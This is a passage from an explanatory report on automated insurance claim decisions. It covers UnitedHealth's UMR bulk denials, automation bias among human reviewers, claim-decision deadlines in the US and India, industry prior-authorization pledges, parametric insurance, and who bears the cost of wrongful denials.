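UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request class certification, which would let them represent everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

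### The bulk denials at UMR

The Labor Department accused the administrator UMR, another UnitedHealth subsidiary, of denying claims in bulk. *US Department of Labor sues Wisconsin-based third-party claims administrator* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2023) announced the suit, which concerned emergency room and urine drug screening claims at at least 2,136 plans.

BenefitsPRO (2023) reports that, according to the department's complaint, UMR checked emergency claims against two lists of diagnoses. The legal test is whether a sensible person with the patient's symptoms would have sought emergency care. A patient whose chest pain turns out to be indigestion can meet that test and still have a diagnosis that fails the list check. The complaint also alleged that UMR denied every urine drug screening claim from 2015 to 2018 without considering medical necessity. UMR changed the policy after finding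 that 98% of the emergency room denials that were appealed were overturned. That figure leaves out denials that were never appealed, but it should have been an early warning that the rule was wrong.

The case ended without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit, DOL $20 Million Claim Denial Deal Gets Nod* (2025) reports that a court approved a $20.25 million settlement in March 2025 and that UMR promised not to use the disputed procedures. In InsuranceNewsNet's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*, the company says the procedures were "no longer in place".

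### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. A reviewer may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

A reviewer may miss a machine's mistakes out of laziness, but also because most careful checks find nothing. If 85 of every 100 recommendations are right, the reviewer may gradually stop looking. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

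Disagreeing with the machine can also take more effort than agreeing. A reviewer may need only one click to accept a denial, but may have to write an explanation and answer a manager's questions to reject it.

A separate problem is that a machine-written summary can leave out facts the reviewer needs. Suppose one nurse's note in a 200-page hospital chart says that the patient fell twice while trying to reach the bathroom. A language model omits the note from its summary and recommends ending nursing home coverage. A conscientious physician could read every word of the summary, apply Medicare's criteria correctly and still approve a denial that is wrong. More skepticism won't help much, because the summary supports the recommendation and the omission can only be found by opening the chart.

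### Experiments on people with machine advice

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation and was concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better.

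Most of those experiments predate current language models, but the pattern suggests that insurers should use reviewers mainly to judge what happened and why. In the *InsClaimBench* tests, the experts far outscored the software on those questions but barely outscored it on eligibility, so a reviewer who rechecks dates and enrollment would probably add little.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a machine's wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

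A 2025 trial found a similar problem with a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73%, and the others scored 85%. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered the average score on them by about 23 percentage points. All of the physicians had completed training in the use of AI and were free to ignore the advice.

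Good advice from a machine can improve a person's decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues tested 70 clinicians on diagnostic cases. Those with conventional resources scored 75%. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The AI alone scored 90%. Clinicians therefore did better with the AI's help, but there was no sign that adding a clinician improved on the AI's score.

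In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to check an AI's suggestions in an image-labeling task. Some had to correct any mistake they reported, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors.

These were diagnostic and labeling tasks, whereas insurance reviewers work for companies with a financial interest in the decision. Evidence from claims work is scarcer, but it shows that reviewers don't always agree with the machine. In New Zealand's HICO trial, clinical advisors recommended suspension in fewer than a quarter of the cases the tool picked out.

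### What a slower review achieves

Suppose software recommends 1,000 denials, of which 150 are wrong. The table compares three reviewers. Their catch rates are illustrative assumptions, because nobody has published measured rates for insurers' staff at these speeds.

| Time per claim | Wrong recommendations caught | Wrongful denials prevented | Wrongful denials issued | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
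| 1.2 seconds | 2% | 3 | 147 | 20 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 30% | 45 | 105 | 50 hours |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 120 | 30 | 250 hours |

Three-minute reviews prevent 42 more wrongful denials than the fastest reviews and take about 50 more hours of work. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, that is about $177 per denial prevented. Fifteen-minute reviews prevent another 75, at $400 each. If a wrongful denial does $10,000 of harm, both increases in review time are easily worth the money. If the claim is for a $100 test and delay does no medical harm, neither increase is worth it, and the insurer would do better to pay more of these claims without review.

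Reviewing Cigna's 300,000 denials at 15 minutes each would have taken 75,000 hours, or roughly 234 doctors working full-time for two months. At three minutes each, it would have taken about 47 doctors.

The calculation assumes that reviewers never reverse a correct denial. If the slowest reviewer also reversed 5% of the 850 correct denials, the insurer would wrongly pay about 43 claims.

### How to tell whether a review is real

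Time is the easiest condition to check. An insurer's system normally records when a reviewer opens and closes a file. If the median review lasts a few seconds, then in at least half of the reviews nobody read the medical evidence. A long review is weaker evidence that someone did read it, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

The reviewer also needs the original file, with any summary serving as an index to it. A useful summary would link each statement to its source page. But links can't point to a fact that the summary leaves out, so when a decision depends on medical judgment, someone has to read the relevant parts of the record itself.

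Reviewers can record their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. The trial by Everett and colleagues found no clear benefit from this, but the AI there was better than the clinicians, so following it did little harm. Recording a view first should matter more where the software is often wrong. New Zealand's accident insurer goes further and never shows its staff the scores for new claims. Hiding the recommendation also lets an insurer compare it with a reviewer's independent opinion.

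Authority means that a reviewer can reverse the machine's recommendation without a manager's permission. Requiring a manager to approve every departure, as Michigan's consultant proposed, makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. If reviewers must explain their decisions in writing, they should have to do so whether they accept or reject the recommendation.

Quotas can keep reviewers from making their own decisions. A target of staying within 1% of a forecast effectively limits how often staff can disagree with it. Speed targets discourage disagreement less directly, because the quickest way to finish a file is to accept the answer already in it. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had handled, though it says they have no incentive to deny claims.

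The most direct test is to plant cases with known answers. Airport security software does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. An insurer could mix 50 deliberately wrong denials into a reviewer's work and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 15, the true catch rate is probably between about 17% and 43%, precise enough to distinguish the three reviewers in the table. Planted cases also make errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert. The insurer has to remove the planted cases before any letters go out.

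Regulators could also ask insurers to publish override rates, the share of recommended denials that reviewers reverse. In the illustration, the three rates are 0.3%, 4.5% and 12%. A rate near zero is suspicious unless there is good evidence that the software is almost always right. A high rate can also mislead, because a reviewer who reversed 12% of the recommendations at random would catch only 18 of the 150 wrong ones and wrongly pay 102 claims. That reviewer would have the same override rate as the careful one, so the rate needs to be read alongside results from planted cases or an independent audit.

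### Reasons for human review besides accuracy

Even if software made fewer mistakes than people, a claimant might want to be heard by a person before losing something important. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) describes an experiment in which an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion beforehand, some only after the target was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did.

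A claimant may also want reasons from someone who can answer a follow-up question. Software can write a clear letter, and when it applies a fixed rule, it can state the grounds for a decision more exactly than a tired examiner can. But the *InsClaimBench* results showed that a language model can reach the right decision after misjudging one of the rules behind it, so a fluent explanation may not match the grounds for the decision.

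The third reason is responsibility, since a named physician can be questioned, disciplined or sued in a way that a program can't. This works only if the physician had a real chance to decide otherwise. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month and could hardly have answered for any of them. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), describes how people near an automated system can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A physician's quick signature may therefore protect the company more than the claimant.

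In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) described legal proceedings to members of the public, who considered human judges fairer than AI judges. A hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap. Much of the perceived difference in fairness seemed to come from a belief that humans would be more accurate and thorough, and better evidence about either could change that belief.

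*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of applications for things such as loans and club memberships. Accepted applicants felt better about the organization when a human had made the decision, but rejected applicants reacted about equally badly to a human and an algorithm. The result weakens the claim that people particularly resent a refusal by a machine, though being refused a club membership is a poor proxy for being refused nursing care.

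### Could an appeal do the same job?

If claimants mainly need a hearing, reasons and someone responsible, an insurer could let software make the first decision and have a person hear appeals. Reviewers would then spend their time on the claims that people care enough to dispute. Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better than a right to a human one.

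This approach is weak because so few people appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If 10% of the 150 wrongly denied claimants in the illustration appealed and all of them won, appeals would correct 15 denials, fewer than the 45 that the three-minute reviewer would have prevented. Appeals would match the careful reviewer only if 80% of the wrongly denied claimants appealed and won.

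Appeals also come too late for some people. Van Terheyden had already had the blood test and was arguing over $350, so the seven-month wait was mostly a nuisance. A patient who has to leave a nursing home during the appeal may lose the chance to recover there, and winning later can't restore it. An appeal could replace review in such a case only if coverage continued until a person had decided.

An insurer could have a person review every automated medical denial before it takes effect, so that claimants wouldn't need to apply for a review. The value of that review would still depend on whether the reviewer had enough time, access to the file and freedom to disagree.

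## How fast should a claim be decided, and what do the rules on speed encourage?

A careful review may take 15 minutes, but a claimant can wait days for someone to start it. Before New Zealand's accident insurer automated its claims, approving a simple one took an average of 14 hours, nearly all of it waiting. Software can start immediately on the claims it can decide alone, which is probably its clearest advantage over people.

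Lawmakers set deadlines to speed up all insurers, automated or not. The effect of a deadline depends on when the time limit starts, what stops it and what happens when it expires.

### Measured decision times

American insurers in several public programs had to publish their prior authorization response times for the first time in 2026. KFF found that the median for non-urgent requests in 2025 was about one day in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and the marketplace plans, though the law allowed 14 or 15 days. Individual insurers' medians ranged from under a day to four days. For urgent requests, the median was 0.4 days in Medicare Advantage, 0.8 days in Medicaid managed care and 1 day in the marketplace plans, so the large marketplace insurers answered urgent requests no faster than non-urgent ones.

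The median doesn't show how long the slower half of requests take, and insurers don't have to disclose how many decisions missed the deadline. Averages by type of service are more informative. The table gives figures from the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Health plan prior authorization data* (2026), which 15 insurers reported for their most requested services.

| Average hours to a decision | Non-urgent, 2023 | Non-urgent, 2024 | Urgent, 2023 | Urgent, 2024 |
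|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient medical and surgical | 12.1 | 8.3 | 15.6 | 5.5 |
| Outpatient mental health and substance use | 25.1 | 16.2 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Diabetes supplies | 46.3 | 34.6 | 13.2 | 5.5 |
| Inpatient medical and surgical | 52.6 | 39.6 | 14.9 | 22.2 |
| Inpatient mental health and substance use | 28.8 | 45.1 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| Medical equipment | 20.7 | 100.3 | 12.0 | 2.3 |

The regulator does not explain the jump in medical equipment. Decision times for drug requests varied as much. Insurers took an average of 35 hours to decide requests for semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, and less than half an hour for one kind of glucose sensor.

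Neither set of figures separates decisions made by software from those made by people. If software approved 90% of outpatient requests instantly, an average of 8.3 hours would mean the other 10% waited about three and a half days. The published data don't show whether this happened.

There is even less data on speed for motor and home insurance. State regulators count how many claims insurers close within 30 days, 60 days and so on, so a claim paid instantly is counted in the same group as one that took an adjuster three weeks. Lemonade, an American home insurer, has advertised a claim paid in two seconds, but a company's fastest claim doesn't show how long its claims typically take. Motor insurers must file separate figures on digital claims in 2027, which may allow a better comparison.

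### What a day of delay costs

For a driver without a car, the cost of delay is easy to estimate because it is roughly the price of a rental. In medicine, a week's wait may do no harm or may make the treatment impossible. The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) describes Amy Smith, a teacher with bile duct cancer who could be considered for a liver transplant only if the tumor stayed within the liver for at least six months. Her insurer then refused the transplant several times. She eventually won and received a new liver, but if the cancer had spread while she was contesting the refusals, approval would have come too late to help her.

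Many insured adults report delays. In a July 2025 KFF poll, 24% said their insurer had delayed a service, treatment or medication in the past two years.

The referral rule described earlier can take this into account. For a $400 claim and a $20 review, the insurer should pay automatically if the probability p that the claim is payable is above 95%. Suppose the review also takes two days, and each day of waiting costs a person with a payable claim $15. The insurer should then pay at once if (1 − p) × $400 is less than $20 + p × $30, which lowers the threshold to about 88%. An insurer that ignores the claimant's $30 cost of waiting will refer too many claims.

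### When the clock starts

Under many prompt-payment laws, the deadline starts running only when the insurer has a clean claim, one with everything needed to decide it. *Medicare Advantage Determinations and Appeals*, a chart of that program's rules, lists a deadline of 30 days for paying clean claims from patients and out-of-network providers, and 60 days for other claims from those providers. The condition is reasonable when a hospital sends an incomplete bill, but it also gives the insurer a reason to find something missing, since the shorter deadline then doesn't apply.

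Insurers usually owe interest when they pay a claim late. In New York, health insurers owe at least 12% a year. On a $10,000 claim paid 30 days late, that is about $99, more than the insurer would normally earn by holding on to the money. On a $400 claim it is about $4, which is unlikely to affect an insurer's staffing.

The federal rules for employers' health plans have no clean-claim condition. The Department of Labor's *Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation FAQs* explain that the time limit runs from the day the claimant files properly, even if information is missing. The table compares the limits in eCFR's *Claims procedure*, a continuously updated online copy of the regulation, with those for Medicare Advantage.

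| Type of decision | Basic limit | If information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Employer plan, urgent | 72 hours | Plan must ask within 24 hours and allow at least 48 hours for a reply, then decide within 48 hours |
| Employer plan, before treatment | 15 days | One 15-day extension, with at least 45 days for a reply |
| Employer plan, after treatment | 30 days | One 15-day extension, with at least 45 days for a reply |
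| Medicare Advantage, urgent | 72 hours | Up to 14 more days |
| Medicare Advantage, non-urgent, from 2026 | 7 days | Up to 14 more days |

Even with the 72-hour limit, an employer plan can take five days to decide an urgent request without breaking any rule. It can ask for a record 24 hours after receiving the request, allow 48 hours for the reply and take 48 more to decide.

The seven-day limit replaced a 14-day one in January 2026. It also covers Medicaid managed care, but KFF notes that marketplace plans keep their 15-day limit. According to the summary *Electronic Prior Authorization* by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the agency has also proposed limits of 24 hours for urgent drug requests and 72 hours for others, starting in October 2027. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Timeframes and notice requirements for expedited organization determinations* allows an extension in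 urgent Medicare Advantage cases when, for example, the patient asks for one. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Oklahoma's *We're Reducing Prior Authorization Response Times for Medicare Members* (2025) tells doctors that the insurer may also extend the deadline in a non-urgent case when it requests more clinical information.

The time limits for employer plans, however, cover only the decision, and the Department of Labor points out that they set no deadline for payment. After treatment, a plan doesn't have to tell the patient that it has approved a bill in full, so the 30-day limit in effect applies to denials.

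The law allows more time for property claims. California gives motor and home insurers 40 days from proof of the claim to accept or deny it, and an insurer that needs longer must write every 30 days to explain why.

### One incomplete request under three processes

Suppose a surgeon asks an employer plan to approve a back operation. The plan requires six weeks of physical therapy first, and the therapist's record is missing. Under every arrangement, the legal time limit starts on day 0 and the decision is due by day 15.

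Fully algorithmic software can detect the missing record within seconds. It can then lawfully send a notice that describes the record and extends the deadline, which pauses the time limit for a decision. It can also lawfully deny the request immediately, because the extension is optional. The Department of Labor confirms that a plan may generally deny a claim for insufficient information without first asking for the missing information.

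In this example, approve-only software can't deny the request, so it refers the case to an examiner, who opens it on day 3. In the purely human process, the file sits in a queue until day 14, when an examiner notices the gap just in time to extend the deadline.

When the plan asks the claimant for more information, the time limit for its decision is paused until the claimant replies or the deadline for replying passes. The plan then has 15 days to decide.

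| Process | Plan asks for the record | Decision due if the reply takes ten days | Decision due if nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully algorithmic, asks | Day 0 | Day 25 | Day 60 |
| Approve-only, examiner asks | Day 3 | Day 28 | Day 63 |
| Human only | Day 14 | Day 39 | Day 74 |
| Fully algorithmic, denies | Never | Denied on day 0 | Denied on day 0 |

*Assumes that the notice arrives the day it is sent and allows the minimum 45 days.*

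The fastest process in the table is also the worst for a patient who did the therapy. Most of the benefit of automation here comes from detecting the gap on day 0, which software can do without the power to deny claims. An approve-only system could request the record automatically and leave the decision to the examiner.

The examiner can also phone the therapist. A call doesn't pause the deadline, so the decision is still due on day 15. But if the record arrives the next day, the patient can have an approval on day 4.

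In Medicare Advantage, a decision on the same request would be due by day 7, or by day 21 with the longest extension. Under the rule reproduced by FindLaw, a missed deadline counts as a denial, which the patient can appeal.

### Automate, hire or deny

An insurer that can't meet a new deadline with its present staff and software has three ways to comply.

An insurer can approve more claims automatically. New Zealand's insurer lowered its threshold for automatic approval when the claims referred to its staff overwhelmed them. This helps claimants but leads to more wrongful payments.

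The insurer can hire more examiners, which may cost less than it seems because a long queue is often an old backlog that was never cleared. Suppose 100 requests arrive each day and the examiners decide 100 a day, but a backlog of 600 means everybody waits six days. The insurer can end the wait with 600 extra reviews, done once, and some spare capacity for busy weeks, without permanently enlarging its workforce.

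An insurer can also deny any request that is still incomplete at the deadline. Suppose 100 requests each lack a record, and 70 of them are payable. Doctors send 60 of the records within four days and another 35 within 45 days, and five never arrive. If the late and missing records are as likely as the others to support the claim, an insurer that denies incomplete requests after four days wrongly denies 28. Waiting 45 days reduces that to three or four, but some people wait up to 45 days for a decision. Reopening a request automatically when the record arrives, without requiring an appeal, would avoid much of the harm of early denial.

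Shorter deadlines for insurers put much of the pressure on doctors' offices. In Washington State's Medicaid program, the seven-day federal limit led to a rule that providers must answer a request for more information within four calendar days, or 24 hours in urgent cases. Meridian's *CMS Prior Authorization Change Summary* (2025), an insurer's notice, tells providers to send everything with the original request because response times are now shorter.

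There is little evidence on whether insurers respond by denying more. Washington State's own tighter limits for private plans took effect in January 2024, so the earlier table compares the years before and after. Average decision times fell by about a third for outpatient care but rose for equipment and inpatient mental health care. The approval rate for the most requested services rose slightly, from 89.2% to 90.5%. This is some evidence against the fear of mass denials, though there was no comparison group.

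Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* show that, of 42,983 non-urgent requests, the Medicare plan denied 2,461, approved only two after extending the time for review, and approved 147 after an appeal. The plan may have seldom needed extensions because it collected records quickly, or it may have denied incomplete requests and reconsidered them on appeal. Either practice would produce similar figures. Regulators could find out which occurred by requiring insurers to report denials for missing information separately, and whether anyone had asked for the information.

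### What should happen when time runs out?

Lawmakers can require that a request count as approved if the insurer misses the deadline, as Michigan does for prior authorization. If overdue requests resemble the others in Washington State's data, insurers would have approved about nine in ten of them anyway. Medicare Advantage instead treats a missed deadline as a denial, which would match the insurer's own decision in about one case in ten. The patient then has to appeal because the insurer was late.

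An insurer can get around deemed approval by denying every unread file on the last day. The rule works only if someone must read a file before denying it, and Cigna's 1.2-second signatures suggest that an insurer could easily appear to meet that requirement without anyone reading the file.

A better approach is to set separate deadlines for approval and denial. Software can approve clear cases within minutes, while a reviewer who is inclined to refuse gets several days to read the record and call the doctor. Claimants with good but unusual claims wait longer, so the deadline for denial still has to be firm.

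For lost wages or a damaged car, the law could require the insurer to make a provisional payment if it misses the deadline. This would give the insurer a reason to finish deciding the claim and let the claimant pay the rent in the meantime.

Repeated requests for information need their own limit. An insurer that asks for a chart, then a scan, then a letter can keep a claim incomplete for months. In health insurance, the employer-plan rules partly prevent this because they allow only one extension and restart the clock when the claimant replies, even if the reply is incomplete. Under a clean-claim law, however, each new request can delay the start of the clock. Lawmakers could require insurers to list everything they need in the first letter and forbid later requests unless the reply raises a new issue.

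### India's one-hour limit

India combines very short deadlines with a slower process for denying claims. Under a master circular issued in May 2024 by the insurance regulator, IRDAI, health insurers must decide within one hour whether to authorize cashless treatment, in which the insurer pays the hospital directly. When the patient is ready to leave, the insurer has three hours to give final authorization. If it takes longer and the hospital charges for the extra time, the insurer must pay that charge from its shareholders' funds.

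The penalty suits the harm. A patient waiting for final authorization occupies a bed and may be charged for it, and the rule moves that cost to the company that causes the delay.

An insurer can't reject a claim without approval from its product management committee or a three-member claims review committee. It must also collect documents from the hospital instead of asking the patient for them. Together these rules make approving a claim easier than rejecting it when time is short. But the committee's members work within the insurer, and a committee with hundreds of proposed rejections to review could approve them with little scrutiny. Refusing cashless treatment also harms patients before any committee rejects the final claim, if they have to find the money first and seek reimbursement afterwards.

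### The American insurers' pledge

In June 2025, American health insurers made six promises about prior authorization, with federal officials present. CMS counts 58 original signatories. In the version of the speed promise presented to state regulators in NAIC's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), insurers will issue at least 80% of prior authorization approvals (not 80% of all decisions) in real time by 2027, if the provider submits the request electronically with all the necessary documentation.

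Suppose doctors make 1,000 requests. Half are electronic, 80% of those are complete, and insurers approve 90% of the complete ones. That leaves 360 approvals, and an insurer could keep its promise by answering 288 of them in real time, which is 29% of all requests. The actual electronic share may be below half. According to KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026), a federal official said at the launch that more than half of prior authorizations still went through on paper, by phone or by fax.

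Jeanette Thornton of AHIP, the insurers' association, describes a slightly different goal, which is to answer 80% of all complete electronic requests in real time (Thornton, 2026, *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms*). An answer need not be an approval. Under the federal rules for electronic systems, an insurer can respond by approving, denying or requesting more information, as CMS's *Prior Authorization API* explains. Counting only approvals is the better measure because it gives insurers no reason to hurry a denial.

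Progress so far has been mostly on the other promises. The insurers told regulators that they would require about 11% fewer prior authorizations in 2026, a reduction that AHIP puts at 6.5 million. Removing a requirement saves more time than answering a request quickly, but KFF Health News reports that AHIP did not specify which services were involved, and the figure leaves out drugs. The June 2026 presentation contained no figure for real-time answers. Carelon, which reviews requests for insurers, lists real-time responses as "active today" in its *Progress report*, and Humana's chief executive says in SmartBrief's *AHIP26* that the company processes most claims within 24 hours. Neither statement shows that insurers give 80% of answers in real time, as promised.

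From January 2027, insurers will start to adopt common documentation requirements for 66 services, which should reduce the number of incomplete requests. Eight of the original signatories had not joined that effort when AHIP announced it in April 2026, although one of them, EmblemHealth, later said it would. TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* reports on an industry survey in which only one in ten insurers and other payers was completely ready for the federal electronic requirements that also start in January 2027, and 17% had not begun preparing.

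The promises are not legally binding (RealClearHealth, *Prior Authorization*, 2025). Officials threatened to regulate if insurers didn't make progress, according to Newsday, but the public dashboards they suggested did not exist a year later. In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and other large employers made a similar pledge for the plans they fund themselves (LaPointe, *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*, 2026). Their pledge could matter a good deal, since such plans publish no prior authorization data.

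A fast approval is also worth less if the insurer can still refuse to pay, and a target for quick approvals can't prevent a dispute that starts after treatment. Jocelyn Austin's insurer approved a stay at an addiction treatment center and later refused to pay, leaving a bill of more than $12,000. The insurer had warned in its approval letters that authorization did not guarantee payment. It told KFF Health News that the services differed from those it had authorized and that the record did not support the bill.

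### Paying on a measurement

Parametric insurance avoids most of these delays by changing what the insurer has to decide. The contract names a measurement, such as wind speed or rainfall, and a sum to pay when it passes a set level, called the trigger. Nobody inspects the damage or asks for receipts, so a claimant has almost nothing to leave out. Software can apply the contract as well as a person, because people made the difficult judgments when they chose the trigger.

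The weakness is basis risk, the chance that the measurement and the loss don't match. Jamaica has experienced both a match and a mismatch under the same contract, a $150 million catastrophe bond that the World Bank issued for the country in 2024. Investors put up the money and earn interest on it, but some or all of the money goes to Jamaica if a hurricane's central air pressure falls low enough within defined areas around the island.

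Hurricane Beryl passed along Jamaica's south coast that July as a Category 4 storm, destroying roofs and crops. Its air pressure did not fall to the level that would trigger a payment, so the bond paid nothing. This was correct under the contract, even though Jamaica had suffered a loss. A separate policy with a regional insurance pool did pay.

Hurricane Melissa, a Category 5 storm with far lower pressure, struck Jamaica in October 2025. Within weeks, the World Bank confirmed that the country would receive the full $150 million. An adjuster could not have surveyed the damaged buildings in that time. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank put the physical damage at about $8.8 billion, so the payout covered less than 2% of it.

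A government that needs cash for emergency work can be better off with a partial payment in weeks than an exact one in years. A household with a ruined roof is less able to absorb a difference between the payout and its loss. It could buy a small parametric policy for immediate expenses and keep ordinary insurance, with an adjuster, for the repair.

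## Who gains and who loses money under each approach?

An ordinary policy requires a judgment on each claim, whereas a parametric contract pays according to a measurement. When a claim is judged, the insurer keeps whatever it doesn't pay, even if the refusal was wrong. The choice between software and examiners therefore affects how much an insurer spends on decisions and who pays for the mistakes.

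### What a wrongful denial is worth to an insurer

Suppose an insurer wrongly denies a claim of value V. If claimants appeal a share a of such denials and win a share r of the appeals, the insurer keeps on average

V(1 − ar)

less the cost of making the denial and handling the appeals. With V = $500, a = 10% and r = 80%, it keeps $460 before costs. Those rates are close to Medicare Advantage's. In marketplace plans, where patients appeal fewer than 1% of denied claims after treatment and win about a third of those appeals, it would keep more than $498.

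An insurer profits from a wrongful denial only if it keeps more money than it spends making the denial. If a denial costs $300 because a physician has to read the file and write a letter, the insurer loses money by wrongly denying any claim below about $326. If a denial costs $20, the insurer loses money only on claims below about $22, and if it costs $1, wrongly denying almost any claim is profitable.

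Cheaper decisions also have a legitimate use because they make more bills worth checking. If 5% of $100 bills are not payable, a perfect check saves an average of $5 per bill, so it is worth doing at $1 but not at $20. An insurer that automates its checks may stop paying bad bills it used to let through, or start refusing good ones, and its total spending falls either way. KFF Health News reports that executives of nearly every major health insurer told Wall Street analysts that using AI in coverage decisions would help save money. Patients would care whether those savings come from spending less on salaries, refusing bad claims or refusing good ones, though investors may not.

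### Comparing the accounts

The table uses an example of 1,000 claims for $500 each, of which 900 are payable. A software decision costs $1, an examiner's decision costs $20, and an appeal costs the insurer $100. Examiners wrongly deny 1% of payable claims and wrongly pay 10% of the others. The software approves 810 easy claims, ten of them wrongly. Of the remaining 190 harder claims, 100 are payable. If the software also decides these 190, it wrongly denies 30 and wrongly pays 20.

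| | Fully algorithmic | Approve-only, examiners decide the rest | Examiners decide everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 30 | 1 | 9 |
| Wrongful payments | 30 | 19 | 10 |
| Handling claims and appeals | $1,300 | $4,810 | $20,090 |
| Cost of wrongful payments | $15,000 | $9,500 | $5,000 |
| Kept from wrongful denials | −$13,800 | −$460 | −$4,140 |
| **Insurer's net cost** | **$2,500** | **$13,850** | **$20,950** |
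| Lost by claimants and providers | $13,800 | $460 | $4,140 |
| **Combined cost** | **$16,300** | **$14,310** | **$25,090** |

*Illustrative figures. They leave out appeals against correct denials, lawsuits and any harm beyond the unpaid money.*

The insurer does far better with the fully algorithmic process, mostly because it keeps $13,800 that it owes to other people. When their losses are included, approve-only automation costs the least. If each wrongful denial also caused $1,000 of harm, the gap between the two would widen by $29,000.

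The ranking depends on the software's accuracy. If the software were as accurate as the examiners on the hard claims, full automation would have a combined cost of $10,510, and the $3,800 spent on referrals would bring no benefit.

Lawsuits are a less predictable expense for insurers. One examiner's mistake on a $500 claim rarely justifies hiring a lawyer, but when a faulty rule denies thousands of claims in the same way, lawyers can represent a large group of people with the same complaint. UMR's denials led to a $20.25 million settlement.

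Providers absorb some unpaid bills and pay staff to argue with insurers. *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away* (Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2024) estimated that physicians lost 18% of their Medicaid revenue to billing problems, compared with 4.7% in Medicare and 2.4% in commercial insurance. It also estimated that these problems made physicians less willing to treat Medicaid patients, which can hurt even patients who never filed a disputed claim.

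According to The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*, the hospital chain CommonSpirit puts its initial prior authorization denials at $3 billion in billed charges, and these denials rose 7% in the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year. The sum overstates the loss, because hospitals bill more than insurers normally pay and later win some of these disputes.

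### What discourages wrongful denials

Federal law limits how much of their premiums American health insurers can keep. They must spend at least 80% on care and quality improvement in individual and small-group plans, and 85% in large-group plans, or refund the difference. If an insurer collects $100 million from large groups and spends exactly $85 million on care, it gains nothing by wrongly denying another $2 million in claims, because it has to refund that amount. If it had been spending $90 million, it would keep the $2 million. The cost of handling claims comes out of the insurer's 15%, so even an insurer at the 85% minimum profits from replacing examiners with software.

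The limit can also raise spending. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, found that insurers that had been below the required share increased their claims costs by almost exactly the shortfall, while premiums didn't fall. The limit doesn't apply to plans that employers fund themselves. In those plans, the employer keeps the money saved by a wrongful denial, and the administrator gains only from cheaper processing, unless its contract gives it a share of the savings.

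In many states, a motor or home policyholder can sue an insurer for bad faith if it unreasonably refuses a claim, and can recover much more than the claim was worth. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* argue that software designed to optimize payouts may strengthen a bad-faith case, and they advise policyholders to ask for the software's training data. Patients in employer health plans mostly lack this remedy. Under federal law, a patient who wins usually gets the refused benefit and perhaps legal fees, so the insurer risks little more than paying what it already owed.

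Reputation and competition protect claimants best when customers can see how an insurer treats claims and can leave. A driver can change insurers at renewal, but an employee usually takes the plan the employer picked. In health insurance, competition can even reward strictness, because an insurer known for paying readily for expensive illnesses will attract people who have them and lose money unless someone compensates it for their higher costs.

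### What the evidence says about spending and care

KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts improper Medicare payments at $63 billion for 2026, including $34 billion in the traditional program, or 7.3% of what that program paid. These include payments for fraudulent bills and for proper treatment with a missing signature, and nobody has estimated how much Medicare loses to fraud alone. The government says each dollar it spent on checking saved over $22 in 2025, but this is an agency's estimate of its own success and leaves out the cost to providers.

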